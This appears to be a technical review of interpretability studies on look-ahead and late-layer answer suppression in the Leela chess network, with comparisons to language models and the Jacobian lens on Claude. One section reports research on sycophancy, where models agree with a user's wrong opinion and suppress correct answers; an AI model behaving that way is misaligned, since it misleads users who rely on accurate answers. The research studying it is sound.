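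After layer 11, the third move's target square loses influence and the first move's target takes over. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the test and found the same shift, even in puzzles where the network finds the right move and later drops it. Influence shifts similarly in Gemma-3-27B, from the rhyme word to the newline. The chess network's hidden state at h4 may still contain the future rook move, but the network no longer needs to read it from there.

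The opponent's reply has no comparable effect. In most of these puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, so patching can't separate the two. When the reply lands on a different square, that square still matters little. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious. It is also possible that disrupting the representation of the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

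### Cutting one attention weight

Only attention can carry information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 heads in turn and found that L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) stood out. This head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights on any board. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest is the weight for the first move's target square reading from the third move's. In the example, this would be the weight for g6 reading from h4.

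Setting only this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network uses about 1.5 million attention weights per board, so we would not expect a single one to matter this much unless it carried something important.

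This is the most specific evidence for look-ahead because it identifies a route that information takes and the direction it travels. But the large effects occur in only a minority of puzzles. In the rest, the information may travel through other heads or several routes at once.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar route in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, by breaking down its MLPs and attention into features. They examined a puzzle with the same key moves, knight to g6 and rook to h4. Features for a rook attack are active at h4, and features in the last layer bring this information to g6. The network also represents that Black's pawn on h7 guards g6. This is only one example, but it adds some detail about what information the network transfers.

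Jenner and colleagues also tested whether the network computes the consequences of the third move. They identified 78 heads that attend along the paths of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the heads that match the moving piece, they blocked attention to the third move's target square from every square except the one where the piece starts. In the example, the rook heads could attend to h4 only from d4. The network could then still process the move itself but not what the rook would attack from h4.

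This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Every puzzle had a line that continued beyond the third move, so there were consequences left to work out. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The network apparently uses these heads to compute what a piece would do on a square it hasn't reached yet, although they probably have simpler uses too.

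### Predicting the third move

The remaining evidence comes from a probe. Jenner and colleagues gave it the first move's target square, $t_1$, and trained it to find the third move's target square, $t_3$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_{\ell,y}^{\top}\, U^{\top} V\, h_{\ell,t_1} + c\right)$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ and the number $c$ are learned. The formula copies how L12H12 computes attention, by matching the hidden state at one square against that at another. A second probe of the same form uses the predicted target to find the square the piece comes from.

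On puzzles held back from training, the probe's accuracy for the target square rises through most of the network and peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe on a randomly initialized copy of the network reaches 15%. Guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2%, so even an untrained network preserves enough information about the board for a probe to do better than chance. But most of the 92% must come from what Leela has learned to compute.

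The probe result doesn't by itself show that Leela computes the third move, since a probe would also beat the untrained baseline on a network that only represented which squares are under attack. The choice of puzzles also makes the probe's task easier, because the reply is nearly forced and Leela finds every move of the line. The result is convincing mainly because the interventions identify the same square as important. Patching shows that the output depends on the hidden state there, and the cut in L12H12 shows one way the information reaches the first move.

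The probe's accuracy peaks after layer 12, when the third move's target square has lost much of its influence. A possible explanation is that the probe reads two hidden states. By that point g6 may contain a record of where the third move lands, and the probe would only have to match this record to h4.

### How far ahead the network looks

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. A seven-move line has four moves by the player and three replies. Only about 2,200 seven-move puzzles were suitable, even with looser filters.

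Probes become less accurate for moves further ahead. For the seventh move, they do only slightly better on Leela than on a random network, and patching the move's target square has a small effect. Cruz concludes that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, but the seventh move seems close to its limit.

Accuracy for future moves generally peaks at layer 13 and drops sharply at layer 14, the last layer. Cruz suggests that the drop occurs because the output steps use only the next move, which would make the encodings of later moves transient.

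Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that the influence of a future move depends on both how far ahead it is and how it relates to the two moves before it. The table describes three consecutive moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

| Where the reply lands | Where the player's next move lands | Effect of patching the next move's target |
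|---|---|---|
| **On the square the player just moved to** | Elsewhere | Strong |
| **Elsewhere** | On a third square | Moderate |
| **Elsewhere** | On the square of the reply | Weak |

The knight sacrifice on g6 belongs in the top row. The same ordering holds for moves 1 to 3 and moves 3 to 5, and somewhat less clearly for moves 5 to 7. In some of these puzzles, L12H12 also carries information directly from the fifth move's target square to the first move's. This suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different distances instead of learning a separate one for each.

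But the mechanism varies between puzzles. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, is more important in longer lines without checkmate. Some categories of puzzle don't depend strongly on any single head, and at least one category doesn't follow the expected pattern.

Cruz's probes can also decode the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching the target squares of those replies has little effect when they differ from the player's target squares. So the network encodes the replies, but there is no good evidence that it uses them. Patching single squares could, however, miss information spread over several.

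### Does it consider alternatives?

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead along a single line of play. They use "search" only for comparing several lines, and they don't claim to have found it.

Cruz looked for it in positions where Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move also had to lead to a fairly predictable reply and follow-up, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Of roughly 4 million puzzles, only about 600 qualified.

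Suppose the two lines are A and B. Patching the target square of B's third move often made the network more likely to choose A's first move, and vice versa. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network compares the longer-term consequences of both lines.

The result suggests that the network represents two follow-ups at once and uses each to support the first move that leads to it. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move raises the probability of A's first move. The comparison could therefore happen entirely in the final softmax. Consistent with this, L12H12 seems to carry information within each line in these puzzles, with little exchange between the two lines.

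Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4. They identified the 100 features that most influence each of the network's two top-ranked moves. On average, only 7% of the combined features were in both sets, and this fell to 1.6% when the network strongly favoured one move. Rival moves thus depend on largely separate computations. A search program would also use its results from one line to choose which line to examine next, and neither study shows that Leela does this.

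### How general the finding is

The filters select disproportionately for sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original collection. When the squares differ, nearly all the effects are weaker, and cutting the key weight in L12H12 has less effect than cutting the other 4,095, so this route may be specialized for sacrifices.

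The results also don't explain how Leela arrives at the third move, or show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games, where rules of thumb may be enough for many moves. Cruz acknowledges that the behaviour could be sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning. A network might have learned that a knight sacrifice tends to work when a rook can reach the file it opens. To apply that rule, it would still have to represent a future rook move and use it to choose the knight move, so it would be looking ahead in the sense that Jenner and colleagues test. These experiments don't show whether the rule would work in unfamiliar kinds of positions.

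The convergence on the chosen move's squares appears to be more general. In 1,000 random positions, Lin and colleagues measured how much of the features' influence on BT4's preferred move came from that move's source and target squares. The share grew with depth and was close to 100% by the last layer for the most influential features. The output step requires this convergence for every move, whether or not the network looks ahead, so we should expect the square of a future move to lose its influence in the last layers, even in positions where the network relied on it earlier.

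## Why does a chess network find the right move and then drop it?

In one Lichess puzzle, the player can capture on f1 with the queen and force checkmate on the next move. If we read a move from Leela's hidden states after layer 12, the queen capture has a probability of 88%. Two layers later, at the output, that falls to 5.8%, and moving the queen back to c8 has a higher probability.

Sandmann and colleagues call a position a *forgotten puzzle* when the winning move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They wanted to know whether look-ahead fails in these positions, or whether it works but a later part of the network outweighs it.

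### Reading a move from every layer

The logit lens is simple to apply to most recent language models, because each layer normalizes (rescales) only the copy of the hidden state that it reads, and the residual stream stays a plain sum. Leela normalizes the residual stream itself, after every attention step and every feed-forward step:

$$h'_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}\big(\lambda h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big)$$

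$$h_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}\big(\lambda h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant of about 2.34. A hidden state taken from layer 8 has not gone through twelve of the normalizations that normally come before the output step.

Sandmann and colleagues keep those normalizations in their version of the lens. To read layer 8, they run the network normally through that layer and set the attention and feed-forward outputs of all later layers to zero. The hidden states still pass through the remaining normalizations, without their constant offsets, and the network's output step converts the states of all 64 squares into move probabilities. The result is the policy Leela would have if layers 9 to 14 contributed nothing.

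They then had the policies from different layers play each other, starting from 200 standard openings.

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| **Input** | 351 |
| **Layer 0** | 609 |
| **Layer 5** | 993 |
| **Layer 10** | 1082 |
| **Layer 11** | 1117 |
| **Layer 12** | 1356 |
| **Layer 13** | 1670 |
| **Layer 14 (full network)** | 2268 |

Playing strength hardly changes in the middle layers and then climbs steeply. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the layers' policies were about equally uncertain at every depth, so the layers don't gradually sharpen a single choice. Their rankings of the moves also had little correlation with the final ranking until about layer 12.

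For example, Leela solves one puzzle with a knight sacrifice. The knight move ranks first at layer 6, but a losing queen check ranks first at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move at layer 12. The knight move ends up with 88% probability. It's normal for a move to lead for a few layers and then fall back, and in a forgotten puzzle that move happens to be the right one.

### Sacrifices give way to quiet moves

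Sandmann and colleagues collected many such positions by filtering Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the full network also gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. So in these puzzles, Leela misses only the first move and can play the rest of the line.

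Forgotten puzzles are less common in a general sample. Leela solves 88.6% of 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles. The study's figures imply that roughly 450 of the others are forgotten and about 700 are not solved at any layer.

In the general sample, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. The share of forgotten puzzles with a sacrifice rises to 87% in the larger collection, but the filters used to select that collection favour counterintuitive moves. The network replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68% of cases in the larger collection. A quiet move neither captures nor gives check.

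Leela has a separate output, the value head, that estimates who will win. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy's top move. In one such puzzle, a rook sacrifice on g7 wins the opponent's queen. The value head gives the player a 99.5% chance of winning after the sacrifice, and at least a 91% chance of losing after any other move. Yet the policy assigns 53% to a king move and only 32% to the sacrifice.

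At the forgotten positions, Leela's value head gives the player an average winning chance of only 22%, which rises to 76% once the correct move is played. So the forgetting doesn't mean that Leela evaluates a position as won and then plays something else.

### Look-ahead still works

When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles, they found the same pattern as in solved puzzles, including the shift of influence from the third move's target square to the first move's. Probes can identify the third move in forgotten puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

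The attention weight in L12H12 that links these two squares also matters in forgotten puzzles. In 62% of them, cutting it has a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the queen puzzle, cutting it lowers the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so most of the probability that the move still has at the output depends on look-ahead.

### The last feed-forward step

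In 43.7% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move ranks first after layer 13. That share rises to 63.4% after the attention step of the last layer, so this step seems to bring the move back to the top in some puzzles. When the move ranks first at that point, only the feed-forward network that follows can displace it.

To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used concepts from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine that scores positions with handwritten rules for things like king safety and threats. For a concept $c$ and a position $s$, they measured how much the policy at layer $\ell$ would change the concept's score on average:

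$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at that layer, and $s_m$ is the position after the move. Suppose a layer assigns 80% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 20% to a move that worsens it by 20 points. The layer's preference for king safety is then $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to keeping the player's own king safe and reducing the opponent's threats. This is consistent with quiet moves replacing sacrifices, but the later layers also make Leela much stronger, so the shift could be part of playing better chess.

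### Steering against safe play

A steering experiment tests whether the preference for safety matters. Sandmann and colleagues changed the hidden state of every square at a chosen layer:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, n_\ell\, \hat{v}$$

The direction $\hat{v}$ comes from a gradient. For each of 10,000 ordinary positions, the researchers calculated which small change to the hidden states would most increase the final policy's preference for a concept. They averaged these changes over all positions and squares and scaled the result to length one. The factor $n_\ell$ is the average length of a hidden state at that layer, so $\alpha = -0.5$ means a push away from the concept that is half as long as a typical hidden state. This push is large, and it is the same on all 64 squares.

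Steering at layer 13 against the preference for reducing the opponent's threats worked best, raising the solve rate on the general sample from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the steering strength on one half of the puzzles and measured the effect on the other, averaging over 200 random splits. Steering along random directions helped much less. At $\alpha = -0.5$, the network solved 519 puzzles it had missed without steering and failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the larger collection of forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose it.

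So pushing the network away from safe play is usually enough to restore the winning move. This doesn't quite establish that a preference for safety removed the move, because puzzles reward bold moves, and a general push towards boldness could help regardless of what caused the error. Steering recovered 62% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34% of the general sample's puzzles that no layer had solved.

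Two further results make the explanation more plausible. First, concepts that separate captures, checks or sacrifices well from other moves tend to steer better, but three of the four safety-related concepts steer better than this relationship predicts, so marking such moves doesn't seem to be the only reason they work. Second, steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles, and about three quarters of the gain in the winning move's log odds appeared only in the last layer. Steering early therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the last layer's effect, rather than by helping earlier layers find the solution.

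Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain precisely how the network implements this preference. The concepts come from Stockfish, and Leela may represent safety quite differently.

### Could the right move have come up by chance?

With more layers, the right move is more likely to rank first at one of them by chance. Early layers also favour captures, and 78% of the solutions in the larger collection begin with one. In the puzzle with the rook sacrifice, the capture on g7 already has more than half the probability at layer 2, long before look-ahead has much influence. In some of the 8,648 puzzles, the right move probably ranked first through this kind of luck.

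To estimate how many are not, Sandmann and colleagues first checked where look-ahead was present. They counted it as present if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares, which was true of 86% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test. They then took the 2,068 of these in which the winning move still ranked first after layer 13, and cut the key weight in L12H12:

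| Attention weights cut | Puzzles in which the winning move loses first place |
|---|---|
| **The key weight in L12H12** | 29.9% |
| **The other 4,095 weights in L12H12** | 9.8% |
| **The key weights in L12H12 and L13H3** | 44.4% |
| **The strongest other weight in each of the two heads** | 7.5% |

L13H3, another head that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, seems to act partly as a backup. Look-ahead can also reach the first move's target square by other routes, so these percentages are probably underestimates. The winning move led because of look-ahead in a substantial minority of these puzzles, and may have led for other reasons in the rest.

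The lens could also be misreading the middle layers. A trained readout such as the tuned lens would not settle this, because it learns to predict the final output from each layer, and this training penalizes the disagreements that define forgotten puzzles. The lens used here has no trained parts of its own. Keeping the constant offsets changes the solve rate by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, and forgotten puzzles also appear in every other Leela network the researchers examined. The policies from the late layers also play reasonable chess, which would be unlikely if the readout were badly misaligned.

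Leela never outputs a move from layer 12. Saying that the network "finds" a move there means only that the hidden states would favour that move if the later layers added nothing.

### Did training ask for the winning move?

Leela's policy learns to match a search, so the final layer might be doing what training asked of it. The search repeatedly follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\mathrm{total}}}}{1+N_a}$$

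$Q_a$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached after that move, $P_a$ is the policy's probability for the move, and $N_a$ is the number of times the search has visited it. $N_{\mathrm{total}}$ is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. A low $P_a$ delays the search from trying a good move, but once the search has tried it, a high $Q_a$ leads to more visits. The training target is each move's share of the visits from the position where the search began.

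Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the forgotten puzzles with the original training settings. The correct move received 93.1% of visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned from a target that strongly favours the correct move.

These positions most likely never occurred in training, so Leela has to generalize from others, and most ways of giving up a queen are mistakes. A final layer that makes such moves less likely in general can reduce the average training loss and still be wrong in the positions where the sacrifice is right.

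On forgotten puzzles, the layer-13 policy is closer to the training target than the final policy in 77.5% of cases. But the researchers selected these puzzles because the final policy fails on them, so we can't infer from them whether the last layer is harmful overall. On solved puzzles, the layer-13 policy is closer in only 7.3% of cases.

The tournament is a fairer test of the last layer than the filtered puzzles are. There, the last layer raises Leela's rating by almost 600 points, and by the Elo formula, a player with that advantage should score about 97%. Even on the filtered puzzles, the last layer helps more often than it hurts. Across the solved and forgotten collections, it moves the right first move to the top in about 5,500 puzzles where layer 13 ranked another move first, and displaces the right move from the top in about 3,800.

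In normal use, search corrects most of these errors. The table shows how often the complete engine plays the right first move in forgotten puzzles, by the number of positions it may examine.

| Policy read from | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Last layer** | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| **Layer 13** | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

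### Do late layers replace correct answers in language models?

Sandmann and colleagues point to two similar cases in language models, which usually have no search to correct such errors. In the older case, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (*Overthinking the Truth*, 2023) gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task with consistently wrong labels. In a toy version, the examples might label every vegetable as a "sport". The models tended to copy the mistake when classifying a new item.

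When the researchers used the logit lens to read predictions from GPT-J's intermediate layers, accuracy was similar after correct and incorrect examples until about layer 13, and then diverged. After incorrect examples, the full model was right 37.4% of the time on average across 14 datasets. Removing the contributions of all layers after layer 16 raised this to 47.7%. Removing only the late attention heads worked almost as well, while removing only the late MLPs had little effect. The researchers traced part of the problem to five heads that copy labels from similar examples. Removing those heads shrank the gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect examples by 39%.

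The mechanism is therefore different from Leela's, where the last feed-forward network is mostly responsible for dropping the right move. GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX also gained much less than GPT-J from removing the late layers, only one to three percentage points. Even GPT-J's 47.7% is far below the 65.5% it achieved with correct examples, so its middle layers hadn't computed most of the answers that the late layers got wrong. And copying the labels is arguably a correct response to the prompt, whereas missing a checkmate is clearly a mistake.

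*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) applies the finding by stopping the computation at an intermediate layer, which increases accuracy when the context is misleading. But always stopping Leela one layer early would lower its rating by those 600 points.

The other case is sycophancy, agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions. Seven models agreed with it 64% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed the preference for the user's answer emerging around layers 16 to 19.

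When the prompt contained the opinion, the model did not develop a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer, so this is not a clear case of a model finding an answer and dropping it. That preference appeared only in a separate run without the opinion. Wang and colleagues could reduce sycophancy by patching in hidden states from that run, but in Llama they did so at layer 32, the model's last. A patch that close to the output can change the answer regardless of where the error began.

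In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the opinion takes effect earlier. They patched the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time, with hidden states from a run without an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, this started to restore the correct answer at about layer 12. To find out when the model normally retrieves an answer, they swapped the letters of two options in prompts without an opinion. In this case, patching had almost no effect before layer 17. So the opinion reaches the last position several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and biases what it retrieves. Removing a small set of early attention heads eliminated most of the sycophancy in this model and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions.

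Chen and colleagues found that a largely different set of heads matters when the user merely asks "Are you sure?" Several of these heads encode the model's original, correct answer and seem to suppress it. This looks more like Leela's forgotten puzzles, except that the correct answer is already in the conversation, so the model doesn't have to find it again.

Whether sycophancy involves a late reversal may also depend on the model. In a logit-lens comparison, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that a signal favouring the correct answer peaks before the last layer and then weakens in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but keeps rising through the last layer in Llama-3.1-70B.

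The closest parallel to Leela's behavior comes from a simpler task, counting the characters in a word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) finds that probes can decode the correct count from hidden states, but that late layers make the model less likely to give it as an answer. In one case, the final layer's MLP accounts for almost all of this effect, lowering the probability of the correct count by about 7.5%. But even when a probe can decode the correct count, the model may not have been about to give it.

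Even undoing the suppression may not produce a correct answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), researchers strengthened the support for factual answers that the model didn't give but that could be decoded from the middle of the network. In most models, this recovered the first token of most missed answers, but most of the complete answers were still wrong.

Many errors also start early. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) traced 73 wrong answers from a model that takes audio as input. The wrong concept was already dominant within the first fifth of the layers in 59% of them, and before the output layer in 85%, so late replacement could explain only a small share of that model's mistakes.

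## At which layers do unspoken intermediate results appear in a language model?

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, words for such intermediate results mostly appear between about 40% and 90% of the way through the network. When a calculation has several steps, the results of later steps appear in later layers.

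*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports these findings and introduces the Jacobian lens (J-lens). The J-lens estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, whereas the logit lens targets the next token.

### What a high score means

Suppose we change the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions, so it can alter the last hidden state at position $t$ and at every position after it. For small changes the effect is roughly linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over 1,000 short texts and over pairs of positions $t$ and $t' \ge t$:

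$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, although for Sonnet 4.5 they used the one before it. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual output step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_{\ell,t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h_{\ell,t})\big)$$

This gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If $J_\ell$ left the hidden state unchanged, the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

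Averaging across many texts separates what a representation stands for from how the model uses it in one text. In the sentence about legs, strengthening the representation of "spider" makes the model more likely to output "8". Across many other texts, it mostly makes "spider" more likely, so the lens gives "spider". A high score for a word means that the hidden state contains something that tends to make the model output that word, though the model may not do so in this text.

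The score also doesn't show when the word might come, because the average includes all distances. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the largest effects in the Jacobian are at short range and at a few positions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across distances and contexts. A representation that affects only a distant word, or only one kind of text, might therefore be hard to see.

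Gurnee and colleagues test whether the model uses what the lens shows by swapping two words inside the hidden state. Each token has its own direction at each layer, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. The researchers measure how much of the hidden state lies along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The model then answers "6" instead of "8". On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate result produced the answer that fits the swapped-in result 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

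In Sonnet 4.5, swapping out the intermediate result "spider" takes effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers "8" and "6", which works only in later layers. The model therefore seems to use the intermediate result before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against another explanation, that the "spider" direction contains some of the answer "8" and the swap changes the answer without changing any reasoning.

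An attempt to repeat this on another model gave less clear results. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses to the paper that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worked with two students to build a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They found that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate result. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose representations are closely related. He accepts the paper's central claim that models store intermediate results in a readable form, but this particular evidence for a two-step computation has so far been found only in Claude.

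### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them by depth, from 0 to 100. They distinguished three bands of layers that behave differently on several measures.

| | First third | Middle, about 38 to 92 | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top words match the next token** | Almost never | Sometimes, slowly increasing | Much more often |
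| **Scores concentrate on a few words** | Hardly | Strongly | Less |
| **Same top word at nearby positions** | About as often as by chance | Much more often | Closer to chance |
| **Range of directions the lens can tell apart** | Narrow | Wide | Widest |

In the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. In the middle layers, they contain abstract content, such as "spider" in the sentence about legs. In the last layers, they switch to the token the model is about to output.

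The third row shows how long a concept lasts across positions. The researchers recorded the top word at each position, checked how often the same word was on top a few positions later, and compared this with shuffled positions. The top word tends to recur in the middle layers but rarely does in the last layers, which have to represent a different next token at almost every position.

This measure doesn't imply that concepts have a fixed lifespan. A word could recur because the text stays on the same topic and the model computes it again at each position, but attention also seems to copy such content between positions. The researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads best suited to copying J-lens directions. In the most affected layers, only 67% of the top 25 words at a position stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off randomly chosen heads. The model's most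 likely next token changed at only 5% of positions.

All the measures in the table depend on the J-lens, so the bands could in principle be an artifact of the method. A separate experiment needs no lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", the researchers filled in the last word with a blend of two countries:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

The vectors $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the inputs the model would normally receive for the two names. In the early layers, the hidden state follows the blend of these vectors, so an even mixture gives a state about halfway between the two countries. From a depth of about 38, the state is usually close to one country or the other and switches sharply between them at some value of $\alpha$. The computation therefore changes at roughly the depth where the lens starts to give readable words.

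The middle band also varies with depth. In another experiment, the prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction at depths 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it at depths 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different one. Across the 63 descriptions tested, the earlier representation seems to help the model decide what to do with the concept, while the later one helps it say the word.

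The layer boundaries are approximate. Gurnee and colleagues note that the transitions are more gradual in some models and that sampling only some layers makes them look sharper. Nanda and his students found a similar but less tidy pattern in Qwen 3.6 27B, where the middle layers seemed to form two or three overlapping bands.

### The steps of a calculation

The clearest example of successive results is the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Opus 4.5 completes with 49. The model has to add 4 and 17 to get 21, double this to get 42, and add 7, but it writes only the final answer.

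At the last position of the prompt, all three numbers are missing from the J-lens readout through roughly the first third of the network. They then rise in the rankings together until a depth of about 71, where they separate. The number 21 reaches the top first, 42 follows about eight points deeper, and 49 gets there only in the final layers.

The researchers checked these depths with a form of patching that doesn't use the lens. For example, to change the first result from 21 to 30, they would average the hidden states from many calculations whose first result is 30, subtract the average for those whose first result is 21, and add the difference at one layer. If the model uses the altered number, it should favour 67, since 30 × 2 + 7 = 67.

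Replacing 21 changed the answer only at a depth of about 71, replacing 42 only at about 79, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers. So the answer depends on each result, but only for a short stretch of the network. Once the model has computed 42, replacing 21 no longer changes the answer, much as patching the rhyme word in Gemma-3-27B stops working once the model has copied the rhyme to the newline.

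In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers swapped J-lens directions to find out what the model does with each number.

| Swap | Calculation this implies | Answer that becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| **21 becomes 63** | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| **42 becomes 63** | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| **"Doubled" becomes "tripled"** | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |
| **4 or 17 becomes another number** | A different first sum | Almost no change |

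Inserting 63 leads to different answers depending on which number it replaces. Later layers therefore calculate with the new number, and the swap doesn't just push the model towards a particular output. The word "doubled" appears in neither the prompt nor the output, so the model seems to have combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation before applying it.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the last row that the model performs the first addition without the representations that the J-lens can read. But they made these swaps only in the upper half of the network. The model may have finished using 4 and 17 before those layers, in which case the swaps would have no effect even if it had used those representations.

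The arithmetic result did not replicate in Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda says the cause could be a mistake in the replication or the model's weaker abilities. The model's vocabulary could also be the cause. Nanda notes elsewhere in his commentary that many models split numbers into digits, and for such a model the J-lens has no single entry for "21".

### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens on a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight" as a planned rhyme, and Sonnet 4.5 went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead.

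This is a case of backward planning because the earlier word changed. The model had to choose between "coming", which suits a fight, and "morning", which suits light, before it wrote the rhyme. Nanda considers this good evidence that the model represents the last word and then computes what should come before it.

But this experiment gives weaker evidence about how long the plan lasted than the newline experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku do. The researchers made the swap at every position, including the one that produced "coming", so the result doesn't show whether the model already represented "fight" at the newline or retrieved it only one word in advance. The "light" direction might also make "morning" more likely because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested for such a direct effect in their work on "an accountant" by holding all other features fixed, but Gurnee and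 colleagues don't describe a comparable control for this couplet.

Nanda and his students could not replicate the poetry results in Qwen 3.6 27B. The reason may be the model more than the lens. The older Qwen3 models hardly use the newline for the rhyme, and at least the smaller ones retrieve the rhyme late. If Qwen 3.6 works the same way, we wouldn't expect the J-lens to show a strong plan at the newline.

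### How new content displaces old

A hidden state has a fixed size, so it matters how many concepts it can hold and what removes them. To estimate the number, Gurnee and colleagues approximated hidden states as sums of a few J-lens directions and counted how many directions improved the fit more than random ones would. They typically found about 25 in the middle layers.

That number overstates how many separate ideas the model represents, because several directions can describe the same thing. A better test used lists of 80 words. At every comma, the researchers counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 J-lens words in any middle layer.

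When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read were present at a time. This number didn't grow as the list got longer, because older words dropped out. Only one or two were present at any single layer, so the model can hold more by keeping different words at different layers.

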